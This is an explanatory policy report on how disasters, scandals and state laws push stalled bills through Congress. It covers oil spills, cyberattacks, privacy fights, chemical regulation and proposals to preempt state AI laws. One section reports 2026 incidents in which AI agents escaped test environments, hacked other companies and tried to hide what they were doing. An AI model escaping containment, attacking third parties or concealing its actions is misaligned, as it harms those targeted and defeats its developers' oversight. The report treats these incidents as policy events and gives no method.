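The political scientist Josh Ryan found that passing a law raises later legislative activity in the same area. *Post-Punctuation Policy Shifts* found that state laws on charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, changed in predictable ways after major political shifts. A related law may therefore be a modestly encouraging sign for a stalled bill, but more activity doesn't necessarily mean more laws, and the public concern that produced the first law may also be what keeps Congress working on the subject.

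## When does a disaster or scandal get a stalled bill passed?

Disasters and scandals are the best-known way for a policy window to open, and some sponsors keep a stalled bill ready in case one happens. But most disasters don't lead to a new law. Those that do have usually caused visible damage when organised supporters already had a bill that most gatekeepers could accept. Recent technology scandals have often lacked visible damage, such a bill, or both.

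### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for something that pushes officials to notice a problem. The idea was loose enough to include a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, made it strict enough to test. According to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, Birkland's definition covers an event that:

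- happens suddenly and is relatively rare
- causes harm, or reveals that harm is possible in the future
- concentrates that actual or possible harm on a definable area or a community of interest
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

The last part of the definition matters because of the policy monopolies that Baumgartner and Jones described. If an industry and its regulators learn about a failure first, they can prepare an explanation and keep it among themselves. When everyone learns of the failure on the same day, critics know as much as insiders.

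Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody knows in advance how much attention one will get. The word also keeps the theory from being true by definition, as it would be if researchers counted only disasters that changed policy as focusing events.

Birkland compared congressional testimony and legislation before and after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The comparison shows who testified after an event, what they blamed for it, and whether the extra attention led to legislation.

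The four kinds of event had different effects. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Congress with proposals for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and witnesses talked mostly about relief money. Earthquakes and hurricanes can both destroy a city, so the amount of damage doesn't explain this difference. Organised advocates with specific proposals also seem to matter.

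### Why an oil spill succeeded where a nuclear accident didn't

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Public anger about the damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation, according to Birkland. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against the final text, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990.

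The deadlock began around the time of another large spill. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant broke up near Nantucket, Massachusetts, and spilled more than 7 million gallons of fuel oil, but winds blew the oil out to sea, away from the beaches. The House later passed bills on liability for spills, but the House and Senate couldn't agree, mainly on whether a federal law should override stricter state rules. The Alaskan oil, by contrast, coated hundreds of miles of shoreline, and television news showed dying seabirds and otters.

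By 1989 Congress also had plenty of draft legislation to work from. In 1986 it had created a fund to pay for oil spill cleanup, but it had never authorised anyone to use the money. Environmental groups, fishing communities and coastal states were ready to push for a law. More spills strengthened their case, including three in two days in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas.

Three Mile Island had much less effect on legislation. In March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, frightening people across the country, but it released little radiation and left no damage outside the plant that cameras could film. Birkland attributes the weaker response partly to this lack of tangible damage and partly to nuclear politics already being highly polarised. Supporters could argue that the safety systems had worked, and opponents that the country had been lucky. Regulators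 tightened their rules on operator training and emergency planning, but Congress passed nothing comparable to the Oil Pollution Act.

DeLeo and colleagues describe a similar problem with school shootings, which get enormous attention but don't often change policy. When both sides feel strongly about an issue, each uses a new event to promote its own explanation, and the extra attention doesn't bring them closer to agreeing on the text of a bill.

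A bill that is already written can also pass after an event that gives little reason for it. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* gives the example of moving the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Six months before the attacks, a House member had introduced a bill for a homeland security agency that would have included FEMA. The attacks exposed failures in intelligence and immigration controls, while emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well under terrible conditions. President George W. Bush was at first reluctant to create the department but gave in to political pressure.

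### Later tests of the theory

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, asked whether COVID-19 met the definition. They counted mentions of five diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* in each of the 103 quarters from the start of 1995 through the third quarter of 2020. They then used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts, to estimate how mentions changed with the number of cases.

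Mentions of COVID-19 in the *Congressional Record* doubled with each standard deviation increase in cases, or about 1.7 million cases. DeLeo and colleagues read the coefficient of 0.706 as a rise of almost 70%, but it is a logarithm, as in González-Aller's regressions. Mentions of avian flu rose by about 37% per standard deviation, which was only eight cases. This suggests that a disease can get Congress's attention long before it harms many people. The exact size of the COVID-19 estimate isn't reliable because it rests on just nine months of data.

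The COVID-19 pandemic met only some of Birkland's criteria. It was harmful and relatively rare, but it wasn't sudden or confined to one area, and health officials knew about it before most of the public did. Congress still enacted 11 related laws between March and August 2020. The first, an $8.3 billion response package, took two days from introduction to signature.

Those laws mostly provided money and temporary flexibility, and DeLeo and colleagues found that none of them tried to prevent another pandemic. This suggests that a crisis won't necessarily produce regulation. Relief has grateful recipients and few opponents, whereas a new duty on an industry still faces most of the resistance it faced before the crisis.

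COVID-19 also led DeLeo and colleagues to question the sharp distinction between a sudden event and a problem that shows up gradually in statistics. They argue that when cases accumulate fast enough, people start to treat them as one event. They also cite research finding that a single flood usually didn't open a policy window, but several over the years did.

Smaller disasters allow more comparisons. Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly* describes a 2020 study by Leanne Giordono, Hilary Boudet and Alexander Gard-Murray of how American communities responded to 15 extreme weather events, including floods, tornadoes, wildfires, extreme heat and a landslide, between March 2012 and June 2017. The researchers scored each case on several conditions, then looked for combinations that consistently went with new policies to prepare for future disasters.

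They found two such combinations, both of which required a high-impact event, meaning one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. Change also required concentrated media coverage in communities that leaned Democratic, and recent experience of other unusual weather in those that leaned Republican. Even then, the changes were modest, such as levees, fire breaks and tornado shelters. None of the communities responded with policies to cut carbon emissions, and some changed nothing.

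The researchers studied only fifteen cases, which is few for a method that sorts them by several conditions at once, and they did not include communities without a disaster. The results also probably overstate how readily Congress would respond, because a town council can build a shelter without the consent of a second chamber.

The longest record comes from Switzerland. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) identifies 13 major floods there between 1848 and 2020, only three of which contributed to a fundamental change in flood policy. The table compares those three with two other large floods, using damage figures adjusted to be comparable over time.

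| Flood | Deaths | Damage (million Swiss francs) | Fundamental change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 50 | 1,436 | Yes |
| 1910 | 27 | 584 | No |
| 1978 | 9 | 930 | No |
| 1987 | 8 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 2005 | 6 | 2,800 | Yes |

The three floods that changed policy were the three most expensive of the 13. If cost made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 286, because there are 286 ways to pick three floods from 13. That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers knew how large each flood was when they judged its influence. Some of the links between floods and laws are also weak. For example, the main law they connect to the 1868 flood dates from 1877, nine years later.

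The number of deaths didn't explain which floods led to change, and neither did newspaper or parliamentary attention, which was high only after 2005. Glaus and colleagues conclude that floods led to change only when they did great damage and a group already favoured change. Before the 1868 flood, for example, the Swiss Forestry Association had been arguing that deforestation made floods worse.

Public concern can also fade before legislators act. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* compared changes in opinion from 2010 to 2014 among people who had and hadn't experienced a disaster. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms made no significant difference. Fires increased support for climate policy, but the effect disappeared within a year.

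### Two cybersecurity laws that followed attacks

Congress spent four years on bills to help companies share information about cyberattacks, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Companies worried about being sued for sharing it, so the bills offered them legal protection. Representatives Mike Rogers, a Republican, and Dutch Ruppersberger, a Democrat, introduced one in November 2011. The House passed it in April 2012 by 248 votes to 168, and passed a new version a year later by 288 to 127. The White House threatened to veto both over privacy, and the Senate didn't take up either one.

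In June 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting. The scandal made it harder to pass the bill, which would have given the government more data. A Senate committee approved its own version in July 2014, but that version also failed to become law.

Hackers crippled Sony Pictures in November 2014 and published its internal emails, an attack the US government blamed on North Korea. President Obama sent Congress a new proposal on information sharing in January 2015, and the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill 14 to 1 in March. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2015) records that the House passed two bills, on April 22 and 23. The first protected companies from liability for sharing information if they removed personal details, and the second encouraged them to share it with the Department of Homeland Security.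 The House later combined the two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*.

In June the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of about four million current and former employees. It later found that they had also taken background checks on more than 21 million people. A week after the first announcement, Senate leaders tried to attach the information-sharing bill to the annual defense bill. The attempt failed with 56 of the 60 votes it needed, partly because many Democrats objected to the limits on debate.

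The bill's sponsors, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, spent the following months revising it to answer complaints about privacy. A business coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the revision and opposed an amendment from Rand Paul, arguing that the amendment would undermine the legal certainty companies wanted. In the October debate, Senator Jack Reed praised the sponsors and said the bill would make information sharing faster and broader (Congressional Record, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2015). The Senate passed the bill that day by 74 votes to 21, and it became law in December as part of a government funding bill.

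The second law followed an attack with more obvious effects. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of stations ran out.

Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report attacks. Congress took longer to agree on a reporting requirement for other essential industries. The House included one in its version of the annual defense bill in September, but negotiators left it out in December. On March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Senate passed a reporting bill by unanimous consent. Two weeks later, President Biden signed a funding bill that included the requirement. Companies would have to report serious attacks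 within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

The reporting law is a weaker example of a stalled bill than the 2015 act because Congress considered its direct predecessors within one two-year term, although a Senate bill that failed in 2012 had also included a reporting duty. The Colonial attack also wasn't the law's only cause. In December 2020, the government had discovered that Russian spies were inside several federal agencies after tampering with software from the company SolarWinds. It found out because a private security firm chose to report its own breach, which was a good argument for requiring companies to report breaches.

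### Equifax and Cambridge Analytica

Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, announced in September 2017 that hackers had taken data, including many Social Security numbers, on more than 140 million people. Members of both parties condemned the company, and its former chief executive testified to four congressional committees. Bills to create a national standard for reporting such breaches had existed for more than a decade, but Congress still did not pass one.

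Less than seven weeks after the announcement, the Senate voted to cancel a federal rule that would have made it easier for customers to join lawsuits against financial companies. Vice President Mike Pence broke the tie. In May 2018, Congress required credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free, as part of a law that loosened banking rules. The free freezes helped consumers, but the requirement left people to protect themselves after a breach and did not set a general security standard.

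In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress for two days in April. Senators introduced new privacy bills that month, but no general privacy law followed.

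Both scandals met most of Birkland's definition. The public learned of them suddenly, and they showed that serious harm could follow. But the harm was spread across a large part of the population, and few victims could prove that the breach had caused them a loss. Lawmakers also had no bill that both parties and the main industries accepted. They disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether people should be able to sue, and those disputes kept blocking privacy bills in later Congresses.

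When the public is angry, a large settlement with regulators also lets politicians point to a consequence without passing a law. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission, and Equifax agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million. But these settlements came well after the first wave of attention, so they can't fully explain why Congress didn't act in 2018.

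The 2015 law required much less of industry than a privacy law would have. It offered legal protection to companies that chose to take part. The 2022 law required companies only to report attacks, and large companies had helped shape it. The main obstacles to both laws were disagreements over details. The Equifax breach and the Cambridge Analytica scandal didn't resolve the deeper disagreements about privacy, and there is little reason to think a larger breach would have.

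### Did the event cause the law or only set its date?

A law often follows a scandal simply because scandals are common. Suppose a major cyberattack happens at random about once every four months. The chance of at least one in the six months before any given date is 1 − *e*^(−6/4), or about 78%, so whenever Congress passes a cybersecurity law, its supporters will probably have a recent attack to mention.

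A law is much less likely to follow a rare event by coincidence. If a spill as damaging as the Exxon Valdez happens once in 20 years, the chance of one in the 17 months before a given date is only about 7%. An oil spill law passed within 17 months of the worst spill in decades is therefore much better evidence of a connection than a cybersecurity law passed after another breach.

A disaster's effect also depends on how likely the bill was to pass beforehand. A bill with a 60% chance of passing in each Congress has an 84% chance of passing within two, so a disaster would mostly change when it passes. A bill with a 5% chance in each Congress has less than a 10% chance over the same period. If that bill passes because of a disaster, it probably would not have become law for many years otherwise.

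The information-sharing act looks more like the first kind. The House had passed similar bills twice before the Sony attack. It passed them again, and a Senate committee approved one, before the personnel office disclosed its breach. The 56 votes in June show that the breach alone wasn't enough. Republicans had also won the Senate three weeks before the Sony attack became public, which brought in new committee chairs. Both breaches probably helped get the bill floor time, but a similar law might well have passed within a few years without them.

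The Oil Pollution Act is a better candidate for a law caused by an event. Neither chamber had been willing to give way for more than a decade, but after the Exxon Valdez spill the House accepted a law that left stricter state rules in place. Even so, Congress couldn't have produced such a detailed act within 17 months of the spill if it had been starting from nothing.

A disaster or scandal can also determine which version of a bill passes. A sponsor may have to weaken a bill to win over the industry, but after a disaster the industry may accept a tougher version to avoid an even stricter one. But such events can also ruin a bill's chances, as Snowden's disclosures did for information-sharing legislation and FTX's collapse did for a cryptocurrency bill its founder had supported.

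### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Witnesses later told senators that OpenAI's agents had also tried to hide what they were doing.

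Congress responded quickly. On July 23, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill directly to the OpenAI incident. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

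Activity picked up again in September, after *The New York Times* published more details. In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited that reporting and demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive. The next day, Solender and Curi's *Scoop* (2026) revealed a Senate investigation led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

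The incidents were not the only reason for this activity. By September 10, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating another bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher had largely motivated the bill.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Hawley asked why developers shouldn't pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, said that existing negligence and product liability law might cover some of it, but a clear statute would be better than years of confusing court cases. Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that strict limits would put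 the United States behind China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, whose government censors the internet, would let AI agents operate without restrictions.

By early December, none of this had produced a law. The incidents fit most of Birkland's definition. The news was sudden, it revealed possible future harms, the known victims were a small group of companies, and the public and Congress learned the basic facts at about the same time. But the companies knew first, and important details took weeks to come out. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many other incidents may never become public.

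The incidents differ most from the Exxon Valdez spill in the harm they caused. Nobody died, and most Americans noticed no change in their daily lives. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, called the incidents "warning shots". In this respect they are more like Three Mile Island, where the main concern was also what could have happened. But nuclear politics had already split into two camps by 1979, while the senators demanding answers from OpenAI came from both parties (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

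Advocates were ready. On September 16, a coalition cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The signers included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Lorenz found that this kind of variety is associated with committee attention, although we can't tell from the letter how much each group would spend on the issue.

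Congress was less prepared with a text for frontier AI than it had been for the laws on oil spills and information sharing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills on December 4, two of which had appeared only that week. The bills share a basic structure, which may make them easier to combine, but none has been through anything like the years of negotiation that preceded the earlier laws.

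It is too early to count the incidents as another Equifax. The reporting law took 10 months after the Colonial attack, the information-sharing act took almost 13 after Sony, and the Oil Pollution Act took nearly 17 after the Exxon Valdez. Counted from July 2026, the same intervals would end between May and December 2027, after the current bills have lapsed and a new Congress has begun. Concern about the summer 2026 incidents may have faded by then, unless further incidents renew it.

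## Do state laws push Congress to act?

Public concern after a disaster may last only months, but a state law stays in force until someone repeals or overrides it. Companies that face different rules in different states may then ask Congress for a single national rule, even if they used to oppose any federal law. This pressure helped pass long-stalled proposals on spam email in 2003 and industrial chemicals in 2016, but it has not been enough to produce a general privacy law. Even for the two proposals that passed, showing that state laws shaped the federal law is easier than showing that they caused it.

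### Why companies start to want a federal law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can decide how far to preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further than federal law. National companies usually want a ceiling, and consumer groups usually want a floor.

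Suppose a company spends $80 million a year complying with state laws. Of that, $50 million pays for the protections themselves, and $30 million pays for tracking the differences between states and running separate versions of a product. A single federal law with the same protections would cost the company $50 million. If Congress made that law stricter, the company would still prefer it to the state laws as long as complying cost less than $80 million. The public would get more protection, and the company would still save money.

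The bargain depends on the federal law being a ceiling, which means states can't set stricter rules. If the law were only a floor, a company would still have to follow the stricter states' rules, so it would save much less.

The two sides also have less to bargain over when state laws are similar. If the differences between states cost a company only $5 million, it would reject a federal law that was more than slightly stricter than the state laws. Each side's expectations matter too. Advocates who think the states will soon require $90 million worth of protections will reject a permanent ceiling below that. A company that expects courts to strike down the state laws may reject even a federal law that would cost it $50 million.

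A national average also obscures differences between states. People in states without a law gain the most from a federal one, while people in the strictest state may lose protections they already have. That state is often California, which has the most House members.

### Spam and the California deadline

Members of Congress had been trying to regulate spam since at least 1997, when a Senate bill, S. 771, listed spammers' ability to move easily between states as one reason for federal action. Dozens of proposals failed over the following years, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004). One reached the full Senate in October 2002 with a committee report, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act of 2002* (2002), but it did not become law before that Congress ended.

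States acted on spam before Congress did. Ford (2005), in *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, counted 36 states with anti-spam laws. Only California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had opted in. California passed its ban in September 2003, to take effect on January 1, 2004. According to WilmerHale's *Congress Passes First National Spam Law; Critics Question Whether It Will Work*, the ban covered email sent from California or to anyone there, unless the sender already had a business relationship with the recipient. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message.

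An email address doesn't show where its owner lives. *S. 877, CAN SPAM Act of 2003* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003) found that this made it hard for businesses to work out which state's law applied. A cautious company would have had to follow California's rule nationwide.

*Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) describes how marketers pressed Congress to finish a federal law before the California deadline. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 in October, and President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 16 days before the deadline.

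Under the CAN-SPAM Act, marketers accepted national rules that required them to include a physical address and let recipients opt out of further messages. The rules also banned forged sender details and deceptive subject lines, and the act let the Federal Trade Commission create a national "do not email" list. In return, companies could email strangers without permission, and individual recipients could not sue under the act. The act overrode stricter state rules, but states could still punish false or deceptive email.

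Marketers wanted a national rule that was both uniform and weaker than California's, and they got one. A national opt-in rule would have given them only uniformity. The act did little to reduce spam at first. Ford cites a security company's finding that only 1% of spam complied with it after seven months. Stricter state laws might not have done much better, since many spammers hid their identities or worked from abroad.

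California's deadline is a good explanation for the speed of the final votes but a weaker one for why Congress passed a law at all. A Senate committee had approved the bill in June, before California acted, and spam made up more than half of all email for the first time that year. Congress might well have passed a spam law in 2004 without California's deadline, though marketers would have had less reason to push for quick passage.

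### A longer bargain over chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate industrial chemicals but made that power hard to use. The agency needed evidence that a chemical might pose a risk before it could order tests for that risk. In 1991 an appeals court overturned the EPA's ban on asbestos, which discouraged the agency from trying to ban other chemicals.

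States began writing their own restrictions. The old federal law generally let them restrict chemicals that the EPA had not regulated, as the Congressional Research Service (2015) explains. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) describes how the growing number of state rules raised costs for manufacturers and retailers. The industry wanted strong preemption in any reform, and disagreements over preemption had caused earlier attempts to fail.

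Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, had been introducing reform bills in the Senate since 2005. In 2011 he began talks with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, and they introduced a bipartisan bill in May 2013. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later, and Tom Udall of New Mexico took over as the lead Democrat.

Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat who chaired the environment committee, objected that the new bill, unlike those she had worked on with Lautenberg, overrode state laws. In the 2016 debate (*TSCA Modernization Act of 2015*, Congressional Record, 2016), she recalled using "every tool in my arsenal" to bring the bill down until it improved. After Republicans won the Senate in 2014, James Inhofe, who supported the bill, became chair. The committee approved a revised version 15 to 5 in April 2015.

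The chemical industry was used to weak federal oversight, and it made large concessions in the final law. The EPA must review existing chemicals, starting with the most worrying, and must judge their risks without considering the cost of regulation. Companies can't sell a new chemical until the agency has made a finding about its safety. Together they pay up to $25 million a year in fees, and they must justify keeping information secret.

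The states' supporters gave up the floor they wanted, but they limited when preemption applies:

1. Before the EPA begins to study a chemical, states can restrict it as they like.
2. Once the agency announces that it will study the chemical, they have up to a year and a half to act.
3. After the agency sets the scope of its study, new state restrictions have to wait until it finishes or 30 months pass, whichever comes first, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Unraveling the Toxic Substances Control Act Reform Bill*.
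4. If the agency then regulates the chemical or finds no unreasonable risk, its decision overrides conflicting state rules, although states can apply for waivers.

States could keep restrictions they had adopted before April 22, 2016. The first ten chemicals the EPA studied were also exempt from the waiting period. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Senate that accepting preemption had been difficult, and that he and others did so only because they had won a stronger federal programme.

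The House passed the final text of the Lautenberg chemical safety bill 403 to 12 in May 2016. Senator Rand Paul delayed it with a hold, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Sends Chemical Safety Reform Legislation to Be Signed into Law*. The Senate still passed it on June 7, and President Obama signed it later that month. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* argues that the law took too much power from the states, but accepts that they can continue to lead on many chemicals, if not most.

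State laws had more time to influence this bill than they had with spam, but they were not the only pressure on the industry. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA* also mentions falling public confidence in the EPA and customers' demands to stop using certain chemicals. A stronger federal regulator could help with both. The change of committee chair was also important, because the industry had wanted a national law for years while Boxer was in a position to block it.

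### Why privacy has no bargain yet

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. Many people expected Congress to follow, but two disputes have prevented it. Republicans and business groups have generally wanted a federal law that overrides state privacy laws and leaves enforcement to regulators. Democrats and privacy groups have generally wanted to keep stronger state laws and let people sue companies that misuse their data.

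The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was an attempt at a compromise between the two demands. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans. It would also have let individuals sue, but only over certain violations and after a two-year delay. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, with California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán voting against it.

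In September Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker and a Californian, said the bill didn't guarantee the same protections as California's law. The bill never got a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee that would have handled it, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The near-unanimous committee vote was a poor guide to the bill's chances because two of the people who could stop the bill had no part in that vote.

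Cantwell reached her own agreement in April 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act also combined preemption with a right to sue, and strengthened that right by limiting companies' use of forced arbitration. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed the bill because of the lawsuits it would allow. In June the sponsors removed sections on discrimination and on testing algorithms. Civil rights groups withdrew their support as a result, and House Republican leaders still did not back the bill. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee vote minutes before it was due to start, and she left Congress at the end of that term.

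Her successor as chair, Brett Guthrie, set up a privacy working group with only Republican members in February 2025. Congress still had not enacted a comprehensive privacy law by late 2026.

The federal privacy bill did not become easier to pass as more states passed their own laws. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee voted in 2022, and about 20 did by the end of 2024. Most of the newer laws resembled one another and were easier on business than California's. None of them let people sue over general privacy violations, and California allowed lawsuits only over certain data breaches. A company could cover most of the country with one compliance programme, so a federal law would have saved it little money, and a federal right to sue could have cost it a lot.

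### From an AI moratorium to a federal floor

The dispute over state AI laws began in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium offered the states' supporters almost nothing in return, and it included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law on imitations of musicians' voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz and then withdrew her support.

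The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew they would lose. That autumn, House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 telling the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws this way. Courts had not settled the question by late 2026, but Colorado had already replaced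 its 2024 AI law that May, while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. It argued that states should not regulate AI development but should keep general child-protection laws (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

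Later proposals offered more in return for preemption, and the House proposals became narrower in what they would override:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits |
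| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar rules, plus a federal power to halt dangerous models |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet published | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A revised version of the July rules |

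Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, wrote the June draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the draft would turn California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI safety into national standards. State attorneys general could help enforce them. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, without creating an equivalent federal duty for most developers.

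Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group ARI, accused the draft's sponsors of turning a state minimum standard into a federal maximum. ARI was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

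Much of the disagreement was about what "specifically regulating" would mean in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) compares the phrase with the CAN-SPAM Act's "expressly regulates", which covers a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. Bullock thinks courts would probably apply the AI draft to any state law whose main effect was to regulate development. In a 2012 case, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to regulate. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

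Ambiguity in a federal statute is riskier for the states than it used to be. The Supreme Court once presumed that Congress did not mean to override state law, but in 2016 it stopped applying that presumption to statutes with an explicit preemption clause, the Congressional Research Service notes. An exemption for "generally applicable" state laws may also leave much unclear. Just Security traces the phrase to other areas of law, such as religious freedom, and warns that courts may interpret it in ways legislators don't expect.

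Bullock thought the draft had the best safety rules yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. Bullock would support "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules on a subject, such as audits, only if it creates strong federal rules on the same subject. The July bill came closer to this. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), its sponsors matched preemption to the subjects the bill covers.

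They also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the revisions but objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. The chemical law dealt with a similar problem by letting states act until the EPA had reached a certain stage with each chemical. No comparable provision would have kept state AI laws in force until federal audits began.

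The September draft came from Senate talks between Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That is much more than the House had offered in 2025. The text had not been published, so no one could tell from it whether the override of state laws would be equally broad.

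Trahan released her revision on November 19, about two weeks after the midterm elections. It would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Two other frontier AI bills appeared in early December, and Hashim and colleagues note that they would not override stronger state laws either. They call this a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable.

### Do state laws cause federal laws or change their terms?

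State and federal laws often have a common cause, so a federal law that follows a series of state laws is not necessarily a result of them. For example, the volume of spam that led California to ban it also annoyed members of Congress and their voters.

Changes in what an industry asks for are better evidence that state laws push Congress to act. One state law led marketers to want a federal law before a specific date, and chemical companies accepted stronger EPA powers partly to get national rules. In both cases, state laws gave the industry a reason to negotiate over federal legislation instead of blocking it. But they didn't supply a willing committee chair or settle what the federal law should require.

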